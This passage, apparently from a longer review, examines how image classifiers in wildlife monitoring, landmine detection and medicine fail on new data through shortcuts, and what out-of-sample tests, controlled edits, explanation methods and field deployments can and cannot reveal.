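O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite this model as evidence that even large and varied collections don't produce models that transfer, quoting its fall from about 97% to about 36%. The 36% is the worst of four results, and the model lost only five or six points in Saskatchewan, which is outside the country where it was trained. The 97% may also be too high, because camera traps often take several pictures within seconds, and a random split can put near-identical ones in both the training and test sets.

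However, Tabak and colleagues found that accuracy on the outside datasets rose with the number of studies they trained on. This suggests that a broader collection helps, though more studies presumably also meant more pictures, so the experiment doesn't separate variety from quantity. A second network, which only had to decide whether a picture contained an animal, scored 97.3% on pictures from the same sources as its training data and between 90.6% and 94.1% on pictures from South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand. Accuracy can overstate how well such a model works if most pictures are empty. Even so, the easier task seems to have transferred across continents, while the harder one failed within the United States.

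### Why some wildlife models transfer

*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 journal articles on automated analysis of camera-trap pictures and describes the evidence on how classifiers perform at new locations as openly conflicting. Some studies report steep losses in performance, while others report that classifiers trained at many sites transfer acceptably.

Of the 201 studies, 124 (62%) tested a model beyond its training data: 61 held out whole sites, 39 used a different dataset, 15 held out a later period and 9 held out cameras within a site. Another 61 studies relied on a random split, and the remaining 16 did not test generalisation quantitatively. The share of studies that tested beyond the training data has not trended upward since 2020. Where studies measured a drop in performance, it ranged from about six to nearly seventy percentage points.

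Alsini attributes the conflict to breadth of training, arguing that a network learns the scenery when it sees few locations but has to learn the animal when it sees many. Several results in the review fit this explanation. In one comparison of six network designs, accuracy fell from 95.6% at 36 known locations to 68.7% at unseen ones. A detector trained at a single forest site was 96% accurate there but only 47% accurate in dry heathland, no better than chance. MegaDetector, a widely used program trained on pictures from around the world, found 98% of the animals at the same heathland sites, and 99% of its detections were correct. A European classifier with 26 classes correctly classified 93.6% of 213,059 pictures from sites it had never seen.

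There is also good evidence that the scenery plays a role. In one study, isolating the animal from the rest of the picture raised a classifier's accuracy from 57% to 95%. In another, a network given whole pictures had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.27 at sites with an unfamiliar level of habitat disturbance. Cropping the pictures raised the score to 0.73.

Breadth of training data is less convincing as a full explanation. Alsini inferred it by comparing studies that also differ in species, cameras and measures, and the most impressive transfers come from MegaDetector, which has to detect animals but not identify their species. Tabak and colleagues' network was trained on data from 18 studies and still failed in Missouri. MegaDetector also did poorly in some settings. In Arctic tundra, it labelled about 95% of pictures correctly when a moving animal had triggered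 the camera, but under 62% when the camera took pictures at fixed intervals and the animals were often tiny and far away. In pictures from the Everglades, it found only 17% of the snakes.

A result from Guam suggests that training on similar animals can matter more than training on similar scenery. A classifier trained on deer and boar in temperate forests identified the island's deer and pigs in video with 78% to 84% accuracy, while one trained in African rainforest, where the background looks more like Guam's, reached only 39% to 67%. Varied backgrounds also can't help a model identify a species that isn't among its categories. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, notes that a classifier may assign such an animal to the most similar category unless it has an "unknown" option. This is a serious failure in a survey meant to find out which species live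 at a site.

Good average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most to a conservation project. The European classifier was wrong about nearly a third of the pictures it labelled as wolves and more than half of those it labelled as ibex. In a study of three desert species, fully automatic versions of Tabak and colleagues' software, some trained further on regional pictures, were 82% to 96% accurate. But their false alarms biased the estimated share of sites each species occupied by −33% to +166%.

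The most dependable remedy in the review combines broad training with a little local data. Researchers in Australia adapted a global classifier to 15 rainforest species. At cameras it had not seen, its F1 score, averaged over the species, was 0.91, compared with 0.84 for a model trained from scratch on the local pictures. Another team's system for identifying bats had accuracy as low as 18% at caves where the cameras stood at unusual distances or angles. Retraining the detector with 500 labelled examples from the new locations raised its accuracy to at least 95% at all six sites. Alsini concludes that a few hundred local pictures usually restore most of the lost accuracy. This is practical for common animals such as deer, but a project looking for an animal that passes the camera twice a year would have too few pictures, like the clinic with three cases.

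Fixes made for a particular site can also become less effective over time. A classifier used at watering places in Texas correctly identified 96% of pictures without animals in 2017 but only 78% at the same sites in 2019, and it needed retraining.

In medicine, pooling data from more places can make the problem worse. The disentanglement benchmark cites a widely used collection of Covid-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals. Varied data help only if each source includes both sick and healthy patients, or each forest contains a range of species.

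### Larger pretrained models

Foundation models are trained on much broader data, and their results give some reason for optimism. On the subsets that OODSelect picked out, the better vision-language models still outperformed the weaker ones, whereas among models trained only on the familiar data, the better ones did not.

Vision-language models have performed poorly on camera-trap pictures so far. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, scored 0.29 out of 1 when researchers used it to find animals with given attributes in pictures from the Serengeti. Further training on such pictures raised the score to 0.60, but an ordinary image classifier reached 0.68. Another vision-language model in Alsini's review had an accuracy of 84.8% on African pictures and 16.2% on American ones. Adding written descriptions of the animals raised accuracy on the American pictures to between 40% and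 50%.

It is hard to say how much of such a loss comes from shortcuts. *WildIng* (2026), which studies transfer between the two continents, uses 46 classes from the African savanna and 16 from the deserts and woodlands of the American Southwest. The landscape, the cameras and the animals all change at once. A model may fail on a coyote because it relied on savanna grass, or because its training data contained hardly any coyotes.

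For medical images, developers usually adapt a foundation model to their task. They can leave its parameters fixed and train a small classifier on its features, or adjust some or all of the parameters. Phuntsho and colleagues found that none of these options consistently performed best in the 473 studies that made controlled comparisons. Only 10 of the 705 studies in their review reported on calibration or uncertainty, so there is very little evidence about whether predicted risks stay accurate when a model is used at a different hospital.

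Models used in pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope, encode which hospital an image came from, because each laboratory's stains and scanners leave a recognisable signature. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten public models. A classifier could predict the hospital from the models' features more accurately than it could predict the type of cancer. For each image, they also took the images that the model treated as most similar, and compared how many showed the same biology but came from another hospital with how many came from the same hospital but showed different biology. The first group was larger for only one of the ten models, and only slightly.

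The rebalanced X-ray network shows that a readable hospital signature does no harm by itself. De Jong and colleagues found that when a classifier built on these features named the wrong cancer, it tended to confuse the image with images of other cancers from the same hospital. This suggests that the classifier relied on the signature, although the researchers did not change the signature while keeping the tissue the same. Scanning one glass slide on several machines makes that comparison for the scanner's part of the signature, much as the violet ink did for moles.

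If the signature causes errors, removing it should reduce them. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) found such weaknesses in all 20 models they tested, though the severity varied widely. Choosing a more robust model and then correcting its features considerably reduced the diagnostic errors these weaknesses caused, but did not eliminate them. As with brain scans, correcting the features may also remove real differences between patients.

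Another proposal is to change what the large model learns by pretraining it differently. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and combine them into one summary. A standard transformer classified breast ultrasound images reliably, but the patches most similar to its summary often lay outside the lesion. Bai and colleagues report that three other kinds of pretraining brought the model's attention back to the lesion, and that matching images with text worked best.

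These attention maps are weak evidence of what the network relies on. Bai and colleagues mention findings that vision transformers can store information about the whole image in unrelated patches, so a background patch with a high score may hold information about the lesion. The text in their method is a standard phrase made from the image's label, so it adds little information beyond the label.

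### Medical questions without the image

General multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text, can take a different kind of shortcut. A typical examination question describes a patient, shows a scan and offers several answers. If the description mentions an elderly smoker who coughs blood, a model may choose lung cancer without using the X-ray. When a test is supposed to measure how well a model reads X-rays, anything the model can infer from the text is irrelevant to that skill.

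In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues tested six leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six common medical benchmarks. The models often gave the right answer even after the researchers removed the image. They also switched answers after trivial changes to the question, and supported answers with convincing but faulty reasoning. Gu and colleagues conclude that high scores on these benchmarks don't show that a model is ready for use in medicine.

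Wildlife models can be just as sensitive to wording. In one study in Alsini's review, the vision-language model SigLIP classified animal behaviour with an average F1 score of 86% when given full descriptions of each behaviour, and 11% when given only the labels.

Removing the image shows what a model can do without it, but not necessarily what the model does when the image is there. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the image and 65% without it. The image contributes something, since accuracy falls by 15 points when it is removed. But the 65% may include many questions for which the text was enough and the model would also have read the scan correctly. A doctor who knows the patient's history could also guess some of the answers without seeing the scan. The experiment does show that the 80% can't be used to measure how well the model reads scans.

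A stricter test is to keep the text and swap the image for one that shows a different disease. The model should change its answer if it uses the scan, but will repeat the old one if it relies on the text. The difference matters most for patients whose scans contradict the text, such as a smoker whose cough turns out to come from tuberculosis.

The six models' results may not apply to their successors. A newer model might score higher on the same questions because it reads scans better or because it guesses better from the text, and distinguishing between these explanations requires a test that removes or swaps the images.

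## What out-of-sample tests can and cannot detect

Developers can run several tests before anyone uses a model, such as swapping the image in an examination question. A test can expose reliance on a cue only if it breaks the link between the cue and the label, so the choice of test depends on which links each one breaks.

| Test | What changes | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
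| Later period, same site | Season, equipment, mix of cases | Cues that have gone out of date | Cues that stay the same at that site |
| Held-out site, same project | Background, scanner, local population | Reliance on features of the training sites | Cues the whole project shares, such as labelling rules |
| Independent data collection | Often nearly everything, including who takes the pictures | Reliance on the first team's procedures | Cues present in both collections |
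| Subgroup audit | Only which cases count towards the score | Failures hidden by a good average | Groups nobody has defined or labelled |
| Swapped background | The surroundings | Reliance on the surroundings | Cues on the object itself |
| Masked lesion or object | The thing the model should recognise | Predictions that don't need it | Cues underneath the mask |
| Same specimen, scanned again | The scanner | Sensitivity to the scanner | Differences in staining or between patients |

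Independently collected test data differs from the training data in so many ways that a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal its cause. Testers can isolate the effect of the background by changing only the background, but they have to suspect it first. The two approaches therefore work best together, and a study of landmines shows what happens when a team has only the independently collected data.

### Landmines photographed from drones

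The PFM-1, or butterfly mine, is a Soviet-era mine about 12 centimetres wide. Its wings make it spin as it falls, so armies can scatter it over wide areas. Because it is made of plastic, it is hard to find with standard metal detectors. In *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines* (2026), Sharifa Karwandyar, Thomas Pingel and Alex Nikulin tested whether a computer could find these mines in ordinary colour photographs.

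According to Red Sky Alliance's *detecting plastic butterfly landmines from the air*, a team used drones and smartphones to take more than 5,800 training photographs of an inert mine around the campus of Binghamton University, in New York State. The photographs were taken in different seasons and light, and showed the mine on bare ground, gravel, short grass, light snow and dead leaves. The team then trained two versions of YOLOv11, a network that draws a box around each object it detects. The mine-only model learned from these photographs and pictures of empty ground. The other model also learned from COCO, a large public collection of photographs of everyday objects, which gave it practice at telling mines from clutter.

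The team then collected new photographs of the inert mine and of 3D-printed replicas painted to match it, using locations and cameras that were not used in training. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives precision and recall for both models before and after this change. The number of mines missed per hundred is 100 minus the recall. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

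| Model and photographs | Precision | Recall | Missed per 100 mines | False alarms per 100 mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-only, original collection | 57% | 93% | 7 | 70 |
| Mine-only, new collection | 74% | 24% | 76 | 8 |
| With COCO, original collection | 94% | 85% | 15 | 5 |
| With COCO, new collection | 80% | 14% | 86 | 4 |

The abstract by Karwandyar and colleagues gives different figures from Rock-Torcivia's for the original collection, with precision of 78–91% and recall of 76–88%. It describes these as validation results for several variants of the model, while Rock-Torcivia's figures seem to come from a separate test set, which would explain the difference. Both give the same ranges for the new collection. In both, recall fell from at least 76% to at most 24%.

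The mine-only model's precision rose on the new photographs, but the model lost most of its correct alarms along with the false ones. For every hundred mines, it gave about 163 alarms on the original photographs and 32 on the new ones. Precision also depends on how many mines and how much empty ground the photographs contain, so it isn't strictly comparable between the two collections.

Red Sky Alliance reports that the model trained with COCO did modestly better on the new photographs, which is true of precision but not of recall, the share of mines found. Recall matters more to someone walking across the field. The COCO model had the higher F1 score on the original collection (0.89 against 0.71), but the mine-only model had the higher score on the new one (0.36 against 0.24). A team choosing between them by F1 on the original photographs would have picked the COCO model, which found fewer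 mines in both collections.

A drone survey using a detector with 24% recall could miss fewer than 76% of mines, because detectors like YOLO are usually scored on each appearance of an object in each picture, and a drone photographs the same ground several times. If a mine appears in ten photographs and the model has an independent 24% chance of finding it in each, the chance of missing it every time is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. With a 14% chance per photograph, it is about 22%. These estimates are optimistic because grass that hides a mine in one photograph will probably hide it in the next. The real miss rate could lie anywhere between these estimates and the rates implied by the table.

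Test results also depend on the confidence threshold above which a detector reports a box. Unfamiliar ground may lower the detector's confidence for every mine without making mines harder to distinguish from leaves. Lowering the threshold would then recover many of the missed mines. If the detector can no longer tell mines from leaves, lowering the threshold will mainly add false alarms. A single pair of precision and recall figures can't show which problem the detector has, but a curve of precision against recall at every threshold could.

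The researchers intend the system for a first pass to decide whether an area might be mined. Low recall matters less for this purpose. If a field contains twenty mines and the model has an independent 24% chance of finding each, it will almost certainly find at least one. But someone would still have to separate real detections from false alarms, and a survey that found nothing would not justify calling the field safe.

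### Replicas and the letter in the wing

The new photographs differed from the old ones in location, camera and, for the replicas, the mine. The overall drop in performance therefore doesn't show which of these changes caused it. Comparing results for the replicas and the inert mine should help separate the causes, since both appeared in the new photographs.

Rock-Torcivia reports that the models scored between 75% and 80% on precision, recall and a summary measure of the two for replicas, compared with 60% to 70% for inert mines. These figures can't come from the same test as the overall recall of 24%, because recall on a mixed collection is an average of the recall on each kind of mine and would therefore be at least 60%. They may come from a different setting or selection of photographs, so they are informative only about which kind of mine the models detected better. Red Sky Alliance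 agrees that the models detected replicas at least as well as the inert mine.

The researchers suspect that the cause is either imperfect paint or a letter. According to Fenix Insight's *U-PFM-1*, the training version of the mine has a large Cyrillic У cut out of one wing to distinguish it from a live one. The letter was in the training photographs, so a network could have learned to identify the mine by it. The letter would then be a spurious feature, perfectly associated with the label in training but absent from every live mine.

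But the letter alone doesn't explain why replicas were easier to find. Red Sky Alliance implies that the replicas lacked it, so a model that relied on the letter should have done better on the inert mine. The letter could still have hurt detection indirectly, because the ground shows through the hole and makes the wing look different on each new surface, unlike a solid wing. Or the replicas' fresh paint may have stood out more from the grass, or the replicas may have lain where they were easier to spot. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

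Sources differ on whether the models were trained on replicas. Binghamton University (2026) writes that the researchers trained them on replicas as well as inert mines, which would largely explain the replicas' higher scores. The abstract and Red Sky Alliance describe the replicas only as part of the new test set, and the abstract presents training on replicas as a future possibility, so the university's account is probably a simplification.

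A controlled test could show whether the letter affects the model's confidence. The team could print two replicas that differ only in whether the letter is cut out, paint them together, and photograph each in turn at the same spots from the same height. Any consistent difference in confidence would be an effect of the letter. Each replica costs about a dollar in plastic. The same design would work for the white-painted metal band that, according to Fenix Insight, also marks the training version.

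Even a perfect score on the inert mine would be weak evidence of how the model would perform on live ones. The test mine has the same letter as the mine in the training photographs, so the test can't show whether the model relies on that letter, even at a new location. Live mines don't have the letter, so in this respect a replica without it resembles them more closely than the real casing does.

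### Faults in the test itself

A poor result on new data can also come from mistakes in the test. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) re-examined a public collection of photographs of two kinds of landmine, the PFM-1 and the PMA-2. The ordinary test images come from Italy and the out-of-distribution ones from the United States. In the labels for the American images, the numbers for the two kinds were swapped, so a detector that correctly identified a PFM-1 got no credit.

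The study's score, mAP@50, averages precision over recall levels and then over the kinds of mine. It counts a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes is at least half of their combined area. Correcting the swapped numbers raised the average score of one family of detectors on the American photographs by about 25 percentage points, without any change to the detectors or their predictions. With the old labels, this clerical error would have looked like a failure to generalise.

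Even with the corrected labels, a gap remained between the Italian and American images. Of the 35 detectors that Lekhak and colleagues tested, the best on the Italian images scored 0.908, and the best on the American images, a different model, scored 0.799 and found 67.5% of the mines there. As at Binghamton, many things changed together: the country, the slope, the camera angle, the distance, and the size and colour of the mines.

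How strictly a team separates its test images from its training images also affects the accuracy it measures. Lekhak and colleagues cite research by Baur and colleagues on detecting PFM-1 mines from drones, in which accuracy was 99.3% on a partially withheld test set and 71.5% on a completely withheld one. A reader told only that the test set was "withheld" could not have known which figure to expect.

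### External tests that share the shortcut

A model can also pass an external test that it should fail. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on public collections in which the images with and without Covid-19 came from different sources. The networks did almost perfectly on held-out images but much worse on images from elsewhere, where some of the cues that revealed an image's source no longer worked.

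The external test exposed some shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that others may keep working at new hospitals, in which case external data can't show that a model relies on signs of the disease. X-rays of very ill patients share features across hospitals that have nothing to do with the virus, for instance because doctors X-ray these patients in bed.

Suppose that, at both the training hospital and an external one, 80% of patients with Covid-19 and 20% of other patients get a portable X-ray. A model that recognises only whether the X-ray came from a portable unit then has an AUC of 0.80 at both hospitals, by the same arithmetic as for the shadow on the lung. It passes the external test although it can't detect Covid-19, and it would pass at ten more hospitals with the same proportions. Testing it only on patients with portable X-rays would reveal the problem, even with images from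 the training hospital, because the type of unit is then the same for everyone and the AUC drops to 0.50.

So a drop in performance at a new site is better evidence than no drop, because a model that performs just as well there may be recognising the disease or may be relying on a shortcut that also works there.

Most medical-imaging studies have not faced this difficulty, because they ran no external test. Rock-Torcivia cites a 2019 review in which only 6% of publications on AI in medical imaging included external validation, and a later one in which 81% of 86 radiology algorithms were less accurate on external data. Neither figure measures how many teams looked for shortcuts, which is a separate step. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers may report high benchmark scores without considering shortcuts or testing their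 models on subgroups of patients.

### Hidden subgroups

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon et al., 2020) gives evidence that a detector of collapsed lungs can learn to find chest drains. The paper examined a network trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. The network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a drain and 0.77 for those who did not.

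The average AUC did not show this because the collection gives both groups the same label. If both groups are measured against the same comparison patients, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by the number of sick patients in each. A hospital could therefore raise the overall AUC just by adding more treated patients to the test set.

A model can fail this way without using a shortcut. The researchers also looked at the hip-fracture detector from Adelaide, which had still performed well after matching on patient and hospital variables. It found about 98% of fractures overall but only about 90% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures are harder for anyone to see, and they are also the ones a doctor would most want help with.

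Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the subtypes that matter before the test and label each case, but this finds only the subtypes they think of. A reviewer can look for a pattern in the model's errors, such as an unusual number of patients without drains. This doesn't need a list, but the reviewer has to recognise what the errors have in common. A program can also group images by the model's internal features and check accuracy in each group. This needs no extra labels, but it may miss a group whose features are similar to those of other images. OODSelect also searches automatically, but for cases on which the ranking of models reverses.

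Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and the model works equally well for everyone. In small groups, the audit can also miss a real failure, which may not stand out from chance among 15 patients. If a search across groups turns up an apparent failure, the hospital should therefore check it on new patients before blaming or changing the model.

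### Changing one thing in the image

A controlled test measures reliance directly. Let x be an image without the suspected cue and x′ the same image with the cue added. The effect of the cue on the model f is then the average of

f(x′) − f(x)

over many images. Because the patient is the same in both, differences between patients can't account for the result. The ink on harmless moles was a test of this kind, and so were the birds on grey backgrounds.

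Removing a cue may not change a model's prediction even when adding it does. Suppose a model predicts a collapsed lung when an X-ray shows either the collapse itself or a drain. If an X-ray shows both, erasing the drain leaves the prediction unchanged, and a team that ran only this test would conclude that the drain doesn't matter. But adding a drain to a healthy patient's X-ray changes the prediction from no to yes. The team needs to test both adding and removing the drain, on images with and without the disease.

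Masking tests whether a model can do without the thing it should recognise. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-ray Images*, blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained networks on what was left. The results were similar to those with whole images. This is strong evidence that the image collections were confounded, but weaker evidence about any particular published network, which was trained on whole images and could have used the lungs as well. To test a trained network, researchers have to mask its input images without retraining it.

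But the network was probably never trained on X-rays with a black square in them, and its predictions may change for that reason alone. Ordinary scenery had the same effect on the bird networks trained on plain grey backgrounds. Masking a region of the same size elsewhere in the image provides a comparison. If hiding the lungs lowers the disease score no more than hiding a patch of the abdomen does, the network is probably not using the lungs.

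A scanner affects every pixel of an image, so researchers cannot remove its effect by painting over part of the image. They can rescan a tissue slide on another machine, but rescanning a patient is harder because a second X-ray adds radiation exposure, and the patient may have moved or become more ill in between. Researchers can instead edit the image with a generative model, but then they have to check that the model changed only what they intended. An edit meant to add fluid to the lungs might also alter the contrast, and the test would then measure the effect of both changes.

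### Explanation methods

All the controlled tests need a suspect. Explanation methods are supposed to supply one by showing which parts of an image influenced a prediction. The simplest, a saliency map, gives each pixel i the value

|∂f/∂xᵢ|,

which measures how strongly the model's score would respond to a tiny change in that pixel. Drawn over the image, the map shows bright patches where the model is most sensitive.

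Such maps did help with the Covid-19 networks. They often highlighted the markers that show the left or right side of the body, and areas near the edge of the image, where there is no lung. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to make X-rays without Covid-19 look positive and positive ones look negative, and it altered the markers too. A controlled test, in which they moved markers between images, then confirmed that the markers affected the predictions.

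The markers were easy to spot, though, because they are small, separate from the lungs and obviously not part of the disease. A map that highlights the lung is harder to interpret because it shows only a location, and the network could be using a shadow, a drain or the scanner's noise there.

Some saliency maps don't depend much on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained parameters of networks with random ones, layer by layer. The simple gradient maps changed, as they should. But guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives sharper pictures, produced nearly the same map after the later layers were randomized. It mostly traced the edges of objects, which is probably why its maps look convincing.

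In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts. They planted cues in training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tried three kinds of explanation: maps of important pixels, scores for how much a model uses a named concept, and lists of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. These were ineffective when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The pixel maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue it did not use.

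A clean-looking map is therefore poor evidence that a model is free of shortcuts, and the evidence is weakest for cues that people are least likely to think of, such as field strength in a breast scan.

Newer methods try to detect spurious cues without relying on what a person can see in a single image. Achara and colleagues compare three networks: the one under test, one trained on balanced data in which disease and a sensitive attribute such as sex are unrelated, and one trained to predict the attribute. Their method ranks the regions of the image by their importance to each network across the whole dataset. If the tested network's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's ranking is, the tested network is probably using traces of sex. The measures rose with the strength of the association in the training data, and they could distinguish cues confined to one region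 from cues spread over the image. The method can work even when no one can see the cue, but someone must name the attribute and label the patients with it.

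## What field testing adds

Tests that swap an image's background or mask a lesion use existing images and end when the model gives its answer. In a clinic, someone first has to take an image that the model accepts, and a nurse or doctor then has to decide what to do with the result. Any of these steps can fail even if the model is as accurate as promised.

### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

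Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who may take ten weeks to reply. Google built a system that detects diabetic retinopathy in the same pictures with more than 90% accuracy and can return a result within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system at 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them.

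The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Each image also had to be uploaded, and one nurse said that a slow connection one morning meant the clinic could screen only ten patients in two hours.

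Refusing to grade a dark photograph is safer than guessing, so this was not a fault in the usual sense. But the accuracy figure leaves out the patients whose images were rejected, and the screening programme still needs to find the disease in them. Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy, and the system rejects 20 of their images and detects the disease in 90% of the rest, which is 72 patients. If all 20 rejected patients go to the second clinic and the specialist there misses nobody, the programme finds 92. If only half of them can take another day off work, it finds 82. Tests on stored images can't show which result is closer to the truth, because they don't measure how many patients go to the second clinic.

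Google's researchers changed the procedure in response. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began to review the ungradable images alongside the patient's records, and patients no longer got an automatic referral. The problem also occurs outside Thailand. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes research at Temple University in Philadelphia in which photographs from nine primary-care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A developer who collects test images at eye clinics will therefore underestimate how many images the system will reject elsewhere.

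### From silent running to routine use

Hospitals can introduce a model in stages, each of which exposes patients to more risk than the one before and answers a different question.

| Stage | What happens | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The model scores current patients, but staff don't see the scores | Accuracy on inputs as they really arrive | How people will respond |
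| Supervised pilot | Staff use the output, and experts check every case | Problems with the workflow, and accuracy in use | Whether patients do better than they would without the model |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients get care that involves the model | The effect on patients | Other settings and later versions |
| Monitoring after release | The model is in routine use | Changes over time, and failures too rare for a trial | What would have happened without the model |

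Silent running also lets a hospital compare two models on the same patients. It can't detect the kind of trouble the Thai nurses had with referrals, because nobody acts on the output.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a supervised pilot that followed 7,651 patients in the Thai national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Patients got their results and referrals on the spot, and a retina specialist then checked every image. These checks protected patients from the system's mistakes and meant the researchers didn't have to rely only on follow-up of flagged patients. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images or poor vision. The pilot had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether fewer people went blind.

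People's responses to a model are hard to predict from its accuracy. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports an experiment in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy when researchers tested them alone. Volunteers who asked the same kind of chatbot for help did worse than people who used a Google search, because of how the volunteers prompted the chatbot. The experiment was only partway to a field test, since the volunteers weren't patients in need of care.

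A randomised trial measures the combined effect of the model and the people using it. Patients are assigned at random, so the two groups should differ only in whether the model had a part in their care. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that this can fail with AI when people in the control group use AI tools anyway, workers in the two groups influence each other, or the developer updates the model during the trial. It recommends keeping the same version throughout, but the results may then describe a version that is no longer in use.

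Without randomisation, even a large study in real hospitals is open to confounding. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a two-year evaluation of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, in five hospitals. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert went unconfirmed for longer, and found fewer deaths in the first group. The prompt response may have saved lives, but clinicians may also respond faster on well-staffed wards, or to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences.

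### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model before independent researchers published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis.

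Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a small training sample can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes. These codes record that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but a doctor who wants a warning needs to know when it began.

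Timing mattered a great deal. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital and calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions. They evaluated the model on each patient's highest score in the period.

| Predictions that count | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
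|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any order that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row are for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and a blood test for lactate. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria.

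Like the models trained on hospital charges, Epic's model may have picked up doctors' suspicions from their orders. Antibiotics were among its inputs, so when a doctor orders them for suspected sepsis, the score can rise and trigger an alert after she has already suspected it. The model would pass a test at any hospital where doctors order antibiotics for the same reasons. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the data encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

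The orders explain at most part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, because earlier predictions also have less information about the patient's condition. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so the orders might account for about 0.06 of the fall in Epic's model.

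Using the highest score also distorts the comparison. The model produced a score every 20 minutes. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, or about 15 scores, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, or about 258 scores. If the scores were independent random numbers, a patient with sepsis would have a higher maximum than a patient without it only 15 times in 273, and the AUC would be about 0.05. Real scores change slowly, so the effect must be much weaker, but it probably still lowers the AUC. An AUC of 0.47 is therefore poor evidence that the model ranked patients worse than chance at any given hour. There is still good evidence that the hospital's alerts rarely came before the doctors acted, since the model had flagged only one in five cases by then.

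An alert that follows a doctor's suspicion could still be useful, for instance by getting a pharmacist to prepare the antibiotics sooner. Epic made a similar argument when a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that organisations with other workflows had published evidence of benefits to patients. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite a study in which the time to antibiotics did not improve. AUC can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't measure what anyone did after the alert.

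### The second version

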